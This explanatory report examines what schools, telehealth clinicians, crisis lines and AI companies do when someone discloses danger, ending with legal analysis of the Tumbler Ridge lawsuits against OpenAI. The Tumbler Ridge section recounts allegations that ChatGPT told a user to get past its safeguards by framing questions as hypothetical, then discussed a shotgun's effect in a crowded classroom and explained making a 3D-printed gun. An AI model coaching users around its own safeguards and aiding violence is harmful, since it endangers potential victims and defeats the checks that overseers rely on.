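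Officials took the remaining 400 or so alerts seriously, and they have credited the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Whether two false alarms for each real concern is too many depends on what happens after an alert. A quiet word with a counsellor does a pupil little harm. Chele Pierce, a school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told reporters that even a less serious alert gave her a chance to meet a student she didn't know.

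Vancouver's totals are larger. Between October 2023 and October 2024, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils, roughly 10% of the district. At the district's School of Arts and Academics, it was about one pupil in four. The records that Bryan and Lurye examined included more than 1,000 documents flagged for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. Many were serious, but others included an essay on the importance of consent and a silly chat between friends.

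In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme counted nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. Per pupil, that is a tiny fraction of Vancouver's rate. Student behaviour is unlikely to differ that much, so the two districts are probably counting different things. The Polk total may include only the alerts serious enough to reach safety officers. Neither district's figures are a sound basis for predicting how many alerts a school's AI tutor will produce.

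These figures also describe products from a few years ago. Current language models ought to be much better at distinguishing a short story from a confession, but Lurye found that vendors don't disclose their false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't check how much the products have improved.

### Help, arrests and outings

Some alerts bring help. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle-school pupil who was possibly a victim of trafficking wrote messages on a monitored account, knowing that staff would read them. Susan Enfield, the former superintendent, said this was the student's way of asking for help. A Vancouver counsellor who receives three or four alerts a month said that families often had no idea anything was wrong. The counsellor's district contacts parents immediately in about half the cases.

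Other alerts bring in the police. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee joked about killing Mexicans on Thursday after friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican. The joke was in a chat linked to her school email, which Gaggle monitored. Police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and kept her from her parents until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

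That year, Tennessee had passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Under such a law, a school has little room to consider whether the pupil meant it. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had misused the product and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

The arrest of a 15-year-old in Volusia County, Florida, is harder to criticise. According to WESH's *Four kids in Volusia County accused of making school threats* (2025), he typed on his school laptop that he would bring a gun to Deltona High School and shoot another student. The alert went to the school's deputy, who detained him before he got on the bus home. He admitted writing it but said he hadn't meant it. The deputy could not have known from the alert whether he meant it, and waiting until the next morning to find out would have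 been a considerable risk.

Nobody has a reliable national count of such cases. In CDT's 2022 survey, 44% of teachers reported that monitoring had led to police contact with students, but this figure doesn't show how many pupils were contacted or how many alerts led to contact. Laird and colleagues found in 2025 that police contact was still common, but no more so than in the previous school year. Brookings' *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* also cites several recorded cases in which immigration officers contacted students after monitoring software flagged them.

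In Polk County, the alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, the Florida law that lets the authorities hold people for a mental-health evaluation if they pose a risk to themselves or others. That is about one for every seven alerts. This rate might mean the alerts were unusually accurate, or that officers were unusually quick to use the law. The total does not show how many of the children were in danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said many children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging.

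An alert can also reveal something the pupil had reason to hide. At least six Vancouver students were potentially outed to school staff after writing about being gay or transgender, or about gender dysphoria. In CDT's 2022 survey, 13% of students said monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Several students can know about the same case, so the share of students who were outed must be lower. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, although most staff had found it helpful.

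Pupils may not realise who is reading what they write. In Vancouver, an unknown person circulated a survey form with the line "I am not a mandated reporter, please tell me the whole truth". One pupil described racist bullying and anti-trans slurs, and Gaggle sent the response to the school.

The Vancouver district then accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents when it answered a request for information about its monitoring. Anyone with the link could open Gaggle's screenshots. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but it leaves the links open until then so that staff can respond quickly on their phones at night.

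### What nobody has measured

There is little evidence on whether monitoring makes pupils safer. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that it measurably reduces suicide or violence. The research organisation RAND similarly found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks in 2023. Its study, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), described such tools as a natural step for schools facing a youth mental-health crisis but found limited understanding of how they work. In July 2025, O'Daffer and Bloss still reported a lack of research on whether the tools are effective, and no later evaluation appears to have filled the gap.

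Schools could collect much of what is missing. One report, summarised by District Administration, advises them to track how staff respond to each alert, including police involvement, discipline and false positives. Owasso's officials told reporters that they believed the software had saved lives but that they did not track its effectiveness. A count of false alarms would not be enough, because it leaves out the pupils whom the software missed. To find them, a school would have to check known cases of abuse or self-harm to see whether the child had typed anything relevant beforehand.

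Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher, pointed out that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver's latest three-year Gaggle contract cost $328,036, roughly what the district would have paid for one more counsellor.

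## What do telehealth and crisis services do when someone discloses danger?

Telehealth and crisis services may struggle to locate someone who discloses danger. A therapist on a video call may be hundreds of miles from her patient, and a volunteer on a text line may have only a phone number. A school can usually find a pupil who has typed something worrying, because it knows her name and expects her in class the next morning. Crisis lines have dealt with the problem of distance and anonymity for more than half a century and telehealth clinicians for a few decades, so their procedures are the closest thing to a model for AI products.

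### Preparing for an emergency by video

Telehealth clinicians do much of their emergency work before an emergency occurs, starting with informed consent. In California, psychologists must tell patients about the risks to confidentiality and data security and the chance of losing the connection, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Standards of Practice for Telehealth Regulation Advisory*. Clinicians also explain the limits of confidentiality, including what they may have to pass on, such as the abuse of a child or a plan to kill someone, so that patients can decide what to tell them.

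The clinician also records where the patient is. *Creating an emergency plan for telebehavioral health*, a checklist from the federal Department of Health and Human Services, advises confirming the patient's address at the time of the visit and noting the numbers of the local police, fire service, mobile crisis unit and nearest emergency room. A clinician who dials 911 reaches the emergency services near her own office, so she needs the numbers for the patient's area. The checklist also calls for the name of a relative, friend or neighbour close to the patient, the patient's permission to contact that person, and a plan for what to do if the connection drops in a crisis.

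Under the California rule in force since 1 January 2026, set out in the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), family therapists, clinical social workers and professional counsellors must ask for the client's full name and present address at the start of every telehealth session and record both. Failing to do so is unprofessional conduct. A home address on file would not be enough, because the client may be somewhere else during the session.

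If the patient mentions suicide, the clinician assesses the risk. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the most notable tool for this, the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives clinicians shared terms for severity. The risk ranges from a passive wish to be dead, through active thoughts, planning and intent, to preparation and an attempt. A person's risk can rise or fall within one conversation. Even a careful assessment is a poor predictor of suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will kill themselves over the next couple of years.

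Most patients who disclose suicidal thoughts need something less drastic than an ambulance, often a safety plan that they write with their clinician. The plan lists the patient's warning signs, ways of coping and people to call, and covers how to keep the means of suicide out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. For patients at elevated risk, the Maryland Department of Health advised clinicians to screen again at every contact, keep the plan up to date and consider two sessions a week.

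If the plan will not keep the patient safe, the clinician can phone the neighbour, ask for a mobile crisis team (mental-health workers who visit people at home) or call the emergency services. The American Psychiatric Association's *Patient Safety and Emergency Management* advises staying connected to the patient, if possible, until help arrives.

### What HIPAA permits

A clinician who telephones the neighbour reveals something about a patient's health, which HIPAA's privacy rule normally forbids without the patient's authorization. Section 164.512(j) of Title 45 of the federal regulations, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, allows an exception under two main conditions. The clinician must believe in good faith that there is a "serious and imminent threat" to somebody's health or safety, or to the public's, and that the disclosure is needed to prevent or reduce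 it. The person she tells must also be able to do something about the threat. According to HHS, that may include the police, the patient's family or the target of the threat, and the clinician may disclose even psychotherapy notes. The disclosure must also be consistent with other laws and professional ethics.

"Serious and imminent" has no precise definition. HHS defers to health professionals' judgement and states in *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat* that it would not second-guess a good-faith belief. A clinician who calls for help and turns out to be wrong therefore faces little risk under HIPAA. The rule does not oblige her to call, and any duty to do so comes from state law or the ordinary standard of care.

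Suppose a patient tells a clinic's intake bot on Saturday night that she plans to kill herself after the weekend, and the clinician opens the transcript at nine on Monday. HIPAA doesn't prevent the clinician from calling for help, because its permission to disclose doesn't depend on how the patient's words reached the clinic. The rule presumes good faith when the clinician's belief that there is a danger is based on actual knowledge, or on a credible statement from a person with apparent knowledge or authority. The patient's own words fit that description well. A bare "high risk" label fits it less well, since the software that produced it is not a person. A sensible clinician who saw only the label would read the transcript or phone the patient before calling anyone else.

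HIPAA applies to most health-care providers and insurers, and to the contractors that handle patient records for them. An outside company that runs a clinic's intake bot is usually one of those contractors. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public generally isn't covered, so HIPAA doesn't require it to keep what users say confidential, and it needs no HIPAA exception to call the police.

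### Abuse of an older patient

Most states require at least some clinicians to report suspected abuse of older people. California's law, section 15630 of the Welfare and Institutions Code, covers people aged 65 and over and younger adults who depend on others because of a disability. Health practitioners must report physical abuse, neglect, abandonment, isolation and financial abuse that they learn of in their professional capacity. A patient telling them about it is enough to require a report. Practitioners must report by telephone or online immediately or as soon as practicable, and follow a telephone call with a written report within two working days.

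A 78-year-old woman with a video appointment about insomnia might tell the intake bot the night before that her son keeps her bank card and shoves her when she asks for it. A clinician who reads this must report it, even though it isn't why she made the appointment. Until someone reads it, no mandated reporter knows about it, but the clinic could still face a negligence claim, as could a school that ignores its alerts.

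The case is harder when a bot condenses the conversation into three lines for a busy clinician. If the summary reads "poor sleep, family stress", she has read the clinic's record of the conversation and still knows nothing about the son. The reporting law probably does not require her to report. In a malpractice case, the question would be whether a competent clinician would have opened the full transcript, and the answer may depend on how reliable the summaries usually are. A clinic can avoid the problem by having the bot copy any mention of abuse into the summary word for word.

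California excuses doctors and psychotherapists from reporting abuse only if three conditions hold. The patient must have a diagnosis of mental illness or dementia or be under a court-ordered conservatorship. The clinician must know of no independent evidence of the abuse, and must reasonably believe, using clinical judgement, that it did not happen. Reading a transcript without talking to the patient will seldom be enough to support that belief.

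HIPAA has a separate provision for adult victims of abuse, section 164.512(c) in the eCFR, which permits reports that state law requires. The clinician must generally tell the patient promptly about the report, unless doing so would put the patient in danger. The son may well manage his mother's online account, so he could see a message from the bot such as "we have reported your concern" before she does.

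### When crisis lines send help without consent

The non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health uses federal money to administer the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres. All the centres must follow the Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). Counsellors must ask about suicide in every conversation. Anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days gets a fuller safety assessment. If someone has acted to harm themselves that day, the counsellor first finds out whether an attempt is in progress.

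A person is at imminent risk if the counsellor concludes that, without intervention, she is likely to seriously harm or kill herself very soon. The counsellor must then try to involve her in keeping herself safe and choose the least invasive step that would work, such as having her agree to go to hospital with a friend. As a last resort, if she remains unwilling or unable to act, or if an attempt is already under way, the counsellor must request emergency services even without her consent. A supervisor must be available at all hours and must review every emergency dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. The centre must also check that the emergency services reached the person.

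The 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026) defines involuntary interventions to include those for people who are medically unable to agree. Figures for dispatch without consent therefore include both someone who passes out during the call and someone who tells the counsellor not to send the police.

Researchers who listened in on calls to American crisis centres in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 suicide attempts in progress, and counsellors sent emergency services to only six. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, traces the network's imminent-risk guidelines to that finding. He also cites the psychiatrist Robert Simon's complaint that the word "imminence" creates "a spell of certitude where none exists", and concedes that two counsellors may judge the same caller differently.

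Crisis Text Line, a separate American charity, uses an algorithm to scan texters' opening messages and move those at high risk up the queue. They reach a volunteer counsellor within 25 seconds on average, according to Crisis Text Line (2020). The counsellor asks about suicidal thoughts, then about a plan, access to the means, and whether the texter intends to act within 24 to 48 hours. A texter with all four is at imminent risk, and the counsellor works with her on a safety plan. If that fails, a clinical supervisor decides whether to call 911 and uses the texter's phone number and carrier to find the right local 911 centre. The counsellor keeps texting her while this happens.

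Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that the charity's model identifies 86% of people at severe imminent risk. The roughly one in seven it misses wait longer in the queue, but a human still asks them about suicide. If a chatbot company relies on a classifier to decide which conversations a person reads, nobody reads the ones it misses.

Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line run by and for transgender people, will not send emergency services unless the caller asks for them. *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* explains that police may harm the caller, an ambulance at the door can out a young person to a hostile family, and a hospital bill can cost someone their home. In Trans Lifeline's 2015 survey of about 800 trans people, roughly a quarter had dealt with police or emergency personnel because of a crisis call, and one in five had been through an involuntary psychiatric hold. Trans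 Lifeline also argues that callers speak more openly when they know nobody will come uninvited. The survey is old, and Trans Lifeline does not describe how it found the respondents, so the percentages may not hold for trans people in general.

Despite this refusal, Trans Lifeline will call the authorities about a credible threat to someone else, or when the law requires a report of child abuse. OpenAI's August 2025 policy drew a similar line between threats to others and self-harm, but a Trans Lifeline caller who declines an ambulance is still talking to a person rather than an AI.

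### How often it happens

Fewer than 1% of calls to 988 lead to emergency dispatch without consent. Drapeau analyses several sets of reports from local centres, and the share is between 0.6% and 0.8% in each. The more familiar figure of "less than 2%" also includes callers who agreed to the dispatch and people the emergency services could not find.

| Centres reporting | Calls answered | Dispatched without consent | Share |
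|---|---|---|---|
| 163 centres, April–September 2021 | 557,567 | 4,043 | 0.7% |
| Local centres in the imminent-risk data scheme, fiscal years 2020–2023 | 1,968,317 | 16,402 | 0.8% |
| National back-up centres, June 2019–September 2023 | 1,155,584 | 7,281 | 0.6% |

Emergency services are much more likely to be sent when callers are at imminent risk. About a quarter of those calls led to a dispatch with the caller's consent, and another fifth to a quarter led to one without it. When a relative or friend rang about someone else, dispatch without consent was more common than dispatch with it. Dispatch rates also vary widely between centres. In a 2007 sample of four, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Drapeau warns that centres reported their own data, often incompletely, and counted cases in different ways.

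KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports 15.8 million calls to 988 since July 2022. If 0.7% of them ended in a dispatch without consent, that would still be about 110,000 dispatches in under four years.

Crisis Text Line's figures are similar, though they don't separate out texters who agreed to an intervention. Its 2020 account gives a rate of 0.82% of conversations, but the explanation a few lines later works out at 0.4%. Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact* (2023) supports the higher figure. It reports that 3% of conversations involved imminent risk and that counsellors de-escalated 69% of those, which leaves about 0.9% of all conversations. In Ireland, spunout's *250,000 Conversations* (2026) reports that its text line made 2,922 emergency interventions in five years, in about 1.2% of conversations. The text line also made 1,303 safeguarding reports to Tusla,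 the state child and family agency. Child-protection reports were nearly half as common as emergency interventions, so a service that plans only for suicide will be unprepared for them.

### Does it work?

The evidence that crisis lines help is fairly good. All nine studies of telephone lines in a 2026 review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, found that suicidal distress fell after the call. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) describes research finding that 11% fewer Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide from July 2022 to December 2024 than earlier trends had predicted, a difference of 4,372 people. The drop was larger in the ten states where 988 calls had risen most. This makes it more likely that 988 contributed, but those states may also have improved their mental-health care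 in other ways.

In a federal survey of 437 adults who had used 988, 88% said the call had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The survey probably underrepresents people who felt betrayed by the service or who died.

None of this shows whether dispatch without consent saves lives, because the studies measure crisis lines as a whole and more than 99% of calls end without such a dispatch. Pew Charitable Trusts found that centres lack meaningful data on what happens to callers afterwards. A centre has to confirm that the ambulance arrived, but it may never learn whether the person went to hospital, received treatment or called again.

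### A therapy app that calls back

Some therapy apps now alert clinicians when a user may be at risk. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) describe two trials of Sona, an AI mental-health chatbot. They are affiliated with the company that makes it. Users filled in a standard depression questionnaire, and any answer other than "not at all" to its question about suicidal thoughts alerted a team of clinicians. An on-screen message told the user that someone would be in touch. In the second trial, another AI model also read each conversation after it ended and raised an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm to the user or others.

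On an outside set of test conversations, the model flagged all 58 that involved active suicidal thoughts and raised two false alerts in the 309 that experts had judged free of any warning sign. The clinicians first tried to make contact about 11 minutes after an alert, on average.

Most users who triggered an alert didn't answer when clinicians tried to contact them. Clinicians reached 25 of 81 in the first trial and 73 of 172 in the second, when they could also send text messages. Of the 99 people they didn't reach in the second trial, 55 later had at least one more conversation with the chatbot, so offering them a clinician through the app might have worked better than calling from a number they didn't know. The team worked around the clock but only on weekdays, and eight of the 50 alerts that came from conversations arrived at the weekend.

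In the second trial, 71 risk assessments were completed. Thirty showed no suicidal risk, 40 showed some risk but no current thoughts of suicide, and one showed current thoughts of suicide and a concrete plan. That person declined to make a safety plan, and the emergency contact did not answer, so the clinician called the county crisis service, which arranged a police visit. The person denied any intention to die, received information about local services and did not go to hospital.

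The participants had joined a study, given an emergency contact and seen a notice that a clinician might call. Several who later gave interviews were still surprised when a clinician called. One interviewee suggested a separate page at sign-up instead of a line among "the thousand pages" of terms of service.

### What general chatbots do

The big AI companies mostly detect suicidal intent to change what the user sees. When Saltz and Leibowicz compared public policies in February 2026, Anthropic had a classifier that displayed a crisis banner in Claude. Google's Gemini offered crisis resources and stopped the conversation if it classified the risk as high. Meta offered outside developers an optional safety model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had no public policy on self-harm. In their primer, written for a workshop of more than 50 AI staff, clinicians and people with experience of suicidal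 crisis, Saltz and Leibowicz add that cutting off a conversation could do harm if the user feels abandoned.

Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to a human instead of giving them a phone number. OpenAI's notices to parents and trusted contacts go further, but only for people who have set them up. When most users of a general chatbot disclose danger, nobody outside the company finds out, and usually nobody inside it does either.

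Much therefore depends on the referral, and people often refuse referrals. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each began with one of 15 clinician-written disclosures, ranging from a wish not to wake up to a stated intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, up to ten times. The user then asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history.

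All 17 chatbots referred the user to outside help in every conversation. 99.7% of the conversations included a referral in the first reply, and nearly all of those named a specific service. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals, so it almost always stopped at the first one, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94. Eight of the 17 stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version stopped sooner.

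Some chatbots stopped recommending help but still paid attention to the danger. The four Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which almost never stopped recommending help, asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed. A worried friend would probably both recommend help and ask about safety. But the chatbots that stopped recommending help earliest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support, and a suicidal person who has just turned everyone else away is in a bad position to depend on a chatbot.

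The chatbots were somewhat more persistent after a stated intention to die than after a passive wish to be dead. They persisted through 1.26 more refusals and were much more likely to bring up help again after the change of subject.

The chatbots differed most clearly from a crisis line in how they responded when users refused help. A 988 counsellor has to look for a less invasive alternative, which is difficult without learning what the caller objects to. The caller may be afraid of the police or the bill, or may have called before and found it useless. The chatbots asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged users to seek help after a refusal.

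The study is limited by its simulated user, who refused in the same words every time and never explained why. The researchers also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that companies may build into their consumer apps, so the ChatGPT or Gemini app could behave differently. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

### Laws on who may offer therapy

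Some states have tried to keep AI from providing therapy. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and, under certain conditions, for tasks such as preparing notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. A Nevada law from the same year forbids companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental-health care. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of what users tell them.

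Illinois's ban on using AI to detect mental states could make patients less safe. An intention to kill oneself is arguably a mental state, so a therapist who uses a classifier to find suicidal messages between sessions may be breaking the law. She could argue that the software only shows her messages and that she does the detecting. A regulator seems unlikely to want to punish her, but a cautious clinic might choose not to scan the messages.

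These laws also do little for someone who confides in a general chatbot. They govern who may offer therapy and how, and a company that doesn't claim to offer it can stay largely outside them. None of the three makes a company tell a human that a user is in danger. (California's separate law on companion chatbots has required them since January 2026 to refer suicidal users to crisis services.)

### Without a location, an identity, a clinician or consent

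Emergency dispatch is the hardest part of these protocols to copy because it needs an address. Crisis lines usually have a phone number, but in the local centres that reported to Drapeau's imminent-risk scheme, about one dispatch in seven still did not locate the caller. A chatbot company may hold only an email address, payment details and an IP address that shows roughly which city the user is in. Police who receive only that may go to the wrong address. A chatbot could ask for the address, as a telehealth clinician does, but a person in crisis would have good reason to wonder why it was asking.

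A missing name matters less, because crisis counsellors help anonymous callers every day and someone can write a safety plan without saying who she is. But without a name, the service also lacks her history. Past attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, and most AI systems have no access to that information. A therapist who has known a patient for two years can also tell when "I can't do this any more" is about her job rather than suicide.

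The lack of a clinician is a bigger problem, because under the human protocols, staff decide whether an emergency exists by talking to the person. Crisis Text Line's counsellors de-escalated 69% of texters at imminent risk. If they had called 911 as soon as a texter met the criteria, they would have sent emergency services to about three times as many people. A company employee who reads a flagged chat an hour later can't ask the user anything, so they have to decide whether there is an emergency without the conversation a counsellor would have had.

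The chatbot can still ask about the user's safety, and nearly three-quarters of first replies in Nepal and colleagues' tests did. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted proposed treating chatbots as "gatekeepers", the term for ordinary people, such as teachers or barbers, who learn to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it. Gatekeepers don't need a licence or an address, so this role suits a chatbot much better than a therapist's does, but the tested models were worst at persuading users to accept help.

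Referral also works better as a "warm handoff", in which one helper connects the person directly to the next. Many people do not follow up an ordinary referral, even from a crisis counsellor. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a review, covers one study in which only 41.9% of callers followed up. A chatbot could open a chat with a crisis counsellor in the same window, if the user agreed, but a counsellor would have to be available. According to KFF, 988 now receives more than 600,000 contacts a month, and the total has often neared or passed 700,000 since late 2025. In a federal survey, 71% of the centres that responded reported staffing problems. OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, although many of them live outside the United States.

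Telehealth's practice of getting consent carries over best to AI assistants if the company asks early. A telehealth patient names a neighbour as a contact before she needs one, and ChatGPT's trusted contact works in much the same way. A contact also helps when the company doesn't have the user's address, since a sister or close friend usually knows where the user lives. But people may choose badly or under pressure, and the 78-year-old woman might well have named her son.

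## Must an AI company protect people whom a user threatens?

Unlike a user who may be in danger, the people a user threatens can't name a trusted contact in advance, and most have never dealt with the AI company. The central question in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting is whether the company has a legal duty to protect them, and no court is known to have answered it.

American common law starts from the harsh rule that nobody has a general duty to control another person or to warn the people that person might hurt, even if a warning would be easy and safe to give. Someone who overhears a stranger in a bar planning a murder has no legal duty to warn anyone.

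Courts make exceptions to this rule for special relationships. A prison must take care to control its inmates, and a school must take care to protect its pupils, because each has taken charge of them. The rule also applies only to bystanders, so anyone whose own conduct helped create a danger generally owes ordinary care to the people it threatens. The victim of a chatbot user can therefore argue that the company's relationship with the user obliged it to act on what it knew, or that the chatbot made the user more dangerous. Most of the debate about a duty to warn concerns the first argument, and it began with a California murder case.

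### The Tarasoff case

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Lior recounts that Poddar's doctors wanted him confined and notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar shot and stabbed her to death.

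Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that therapists have a special relationship with their patients. Once a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins", and accepted that therapists would sometimes have to break a patient's confidence.

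Two details matter for AI companies. The court let the parents' case against the therapists go ahead even though the therapists had already called the police, which is what the Tumbler Ridge families say OpenAI should have done. It also held that the campus police owed Tarasoff no duty, although they had known about the threat and detained Poddar, because they had no special relationship with either Tarasoff or Poddar.

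California's legislature narrowed the therapist's duty in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the state's Civil Code, a psychotherapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who should have seen the danger but heard no threat is generally not liable. A 2013 amendment changed the duty from "warn and protect" to "protect". A therapist can satisfy that duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

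By Lior's count, 29 states impose a mandatory duty to warn or protect. Another 17 allow therapists to disclose a threat but don't require it, and four recognise no such duty in any form. So in 21 states, a therapist who heard Poddar's threat might have no legal duty to warn anyone. If a court in one of those states imposed the duty on a chatbot company, it would require more of the company than of a psychiatrist.

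### What happened before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to alert the police, and the company decided against it. It later said the content had not met its threshold for a referral, which according to Lior required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. OpenAI has since revised the threshold. A federal judge noted in an order of 3 December 2026 that Van Rootselaar opened a second account after losing the first.

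On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother, her stepbrother and six people at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. Five of the dead were pupils. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised in a letter printed in a local newspaper for the company's failure to tell the police about the banned account, but an apology is not an admission that the law required OpenAI to tell them.

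None of this is seriously in dispute, but the contents of the chats are less well established. Most of what the public knows about them comes from a September 2026 article in the magazine Mother Jones, which did not disclose its sources. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises it. OpenAI reportedly closed the first account because Van Rootselaar had asked about mass-killing scenarios targeting a famous real mall. On the second account, ChatGPT reportedly told her how to get round its safeguards by presenting her questions as fictional or hypothetical. After she added the word "hypothetically" to a prompt, it discussed how effective a shotgun would be in a crowded classroom and estimated the number of victims. Mother Jones also reported that ChatGPT told her how to make a 3D-printed gun, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*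 (2026).

Teachers, students and a principal who sued OpenAI on 2 September claim that the company knew Van Rootselaar was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The province of British Columbia, which has also sued, alleges that staff recommended notifying the police and that OpenAI's leadership rejected the recommendation (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). It is established that staff debated whether to call the police, but the claim that they formally recommended it and executives overruled them is so far only an allegation.

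OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and had urged her more than 500 times to get professional help. It also disputes the plaintiffs' claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. It says she complained about the newer version, wrote that she would switch to another AI model, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

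Both versions could be true, since a chatbot can refuse a user 1,800 times and still help her on other occasions. The refusals are good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards usually worked, but they may help the company less than it hopes. If many of them concerned violence and occurred on her second account, a jury might ask why more than a thousand refusals did not lead anyone to look at her again.

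Outsiders will soon be able to check some of this. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused in the December order to keep the quoted conversations sealed. She allowed redactions only for weapons guidance and references to third parties, and told the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints publicly on 8 December. She did not decide whether the complete logs should be public.

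### Would a therapist have had to act?

OpenAI's main defence is that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", which it says arises when a patient "makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person". Even if a court treated OpenAI exactly like a Californian therapist, the families would still have to show that Van Rootselaar had threatened someone identifiable.

On the reported facts, that would be difficult. The scenarios that led to the ban in June 2025 involved a mall, and she attacked her family and a school eight months later. California's supreme court faced a similar problem in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A young offender in custody had said that if he got out he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. The county released him to his mother, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court found no duty to warn, because he had threatened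 a large group rather than an identifiable child.

Other states are less strict. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), Washington's supreme court extended a psychiatrist's duty to all of a patient's foreseeable victims, whether or not the patient had named them. Under that rule the families would have a better case, though they would still have to convince a court that a chatbot company is enough like a psychiatrist to owe the same duty.

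A separate lawsuit is much closer to *Tarasoff*. A woman suing as Jane Doe claims that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions, and that OpenAI knew he was dangerous but failed to warn anyone named in his chat logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI at one point deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. If the allegations are true, OpenAI had the names of people it could have warned. But the flag was for weapons, not stalking, so she will probably need to show that whoever reviewed the account saw the danger to her.

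### Lior's argument for a narrow duty

Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, proposes a limited extension of *Tarasoff* to AI companies. In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), she suggests a duty to warn that arises only when an AI system has flagged a user's behaviour and humans have reviewed it. The duty could start with the most serious and credible threats. She argues that the law may require someone to act if they have special knowledge of a serious threat and can do something about it, even if only by warning the victim or the police.

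**Special knowledge.** An AI company may be the only outsider who knows what a user is planning, but at common law knowledge alone has never created a duty to protect. A person who overhears a threat in a bar has no such duty, and neither did the campus police in *Tarasoff*, who knew about the threat. The plaintiff must also show a special relationship, such as the one between a therapist and a patient, and a person who asks ChatGPT for recipes bears little resemblance to a patient.

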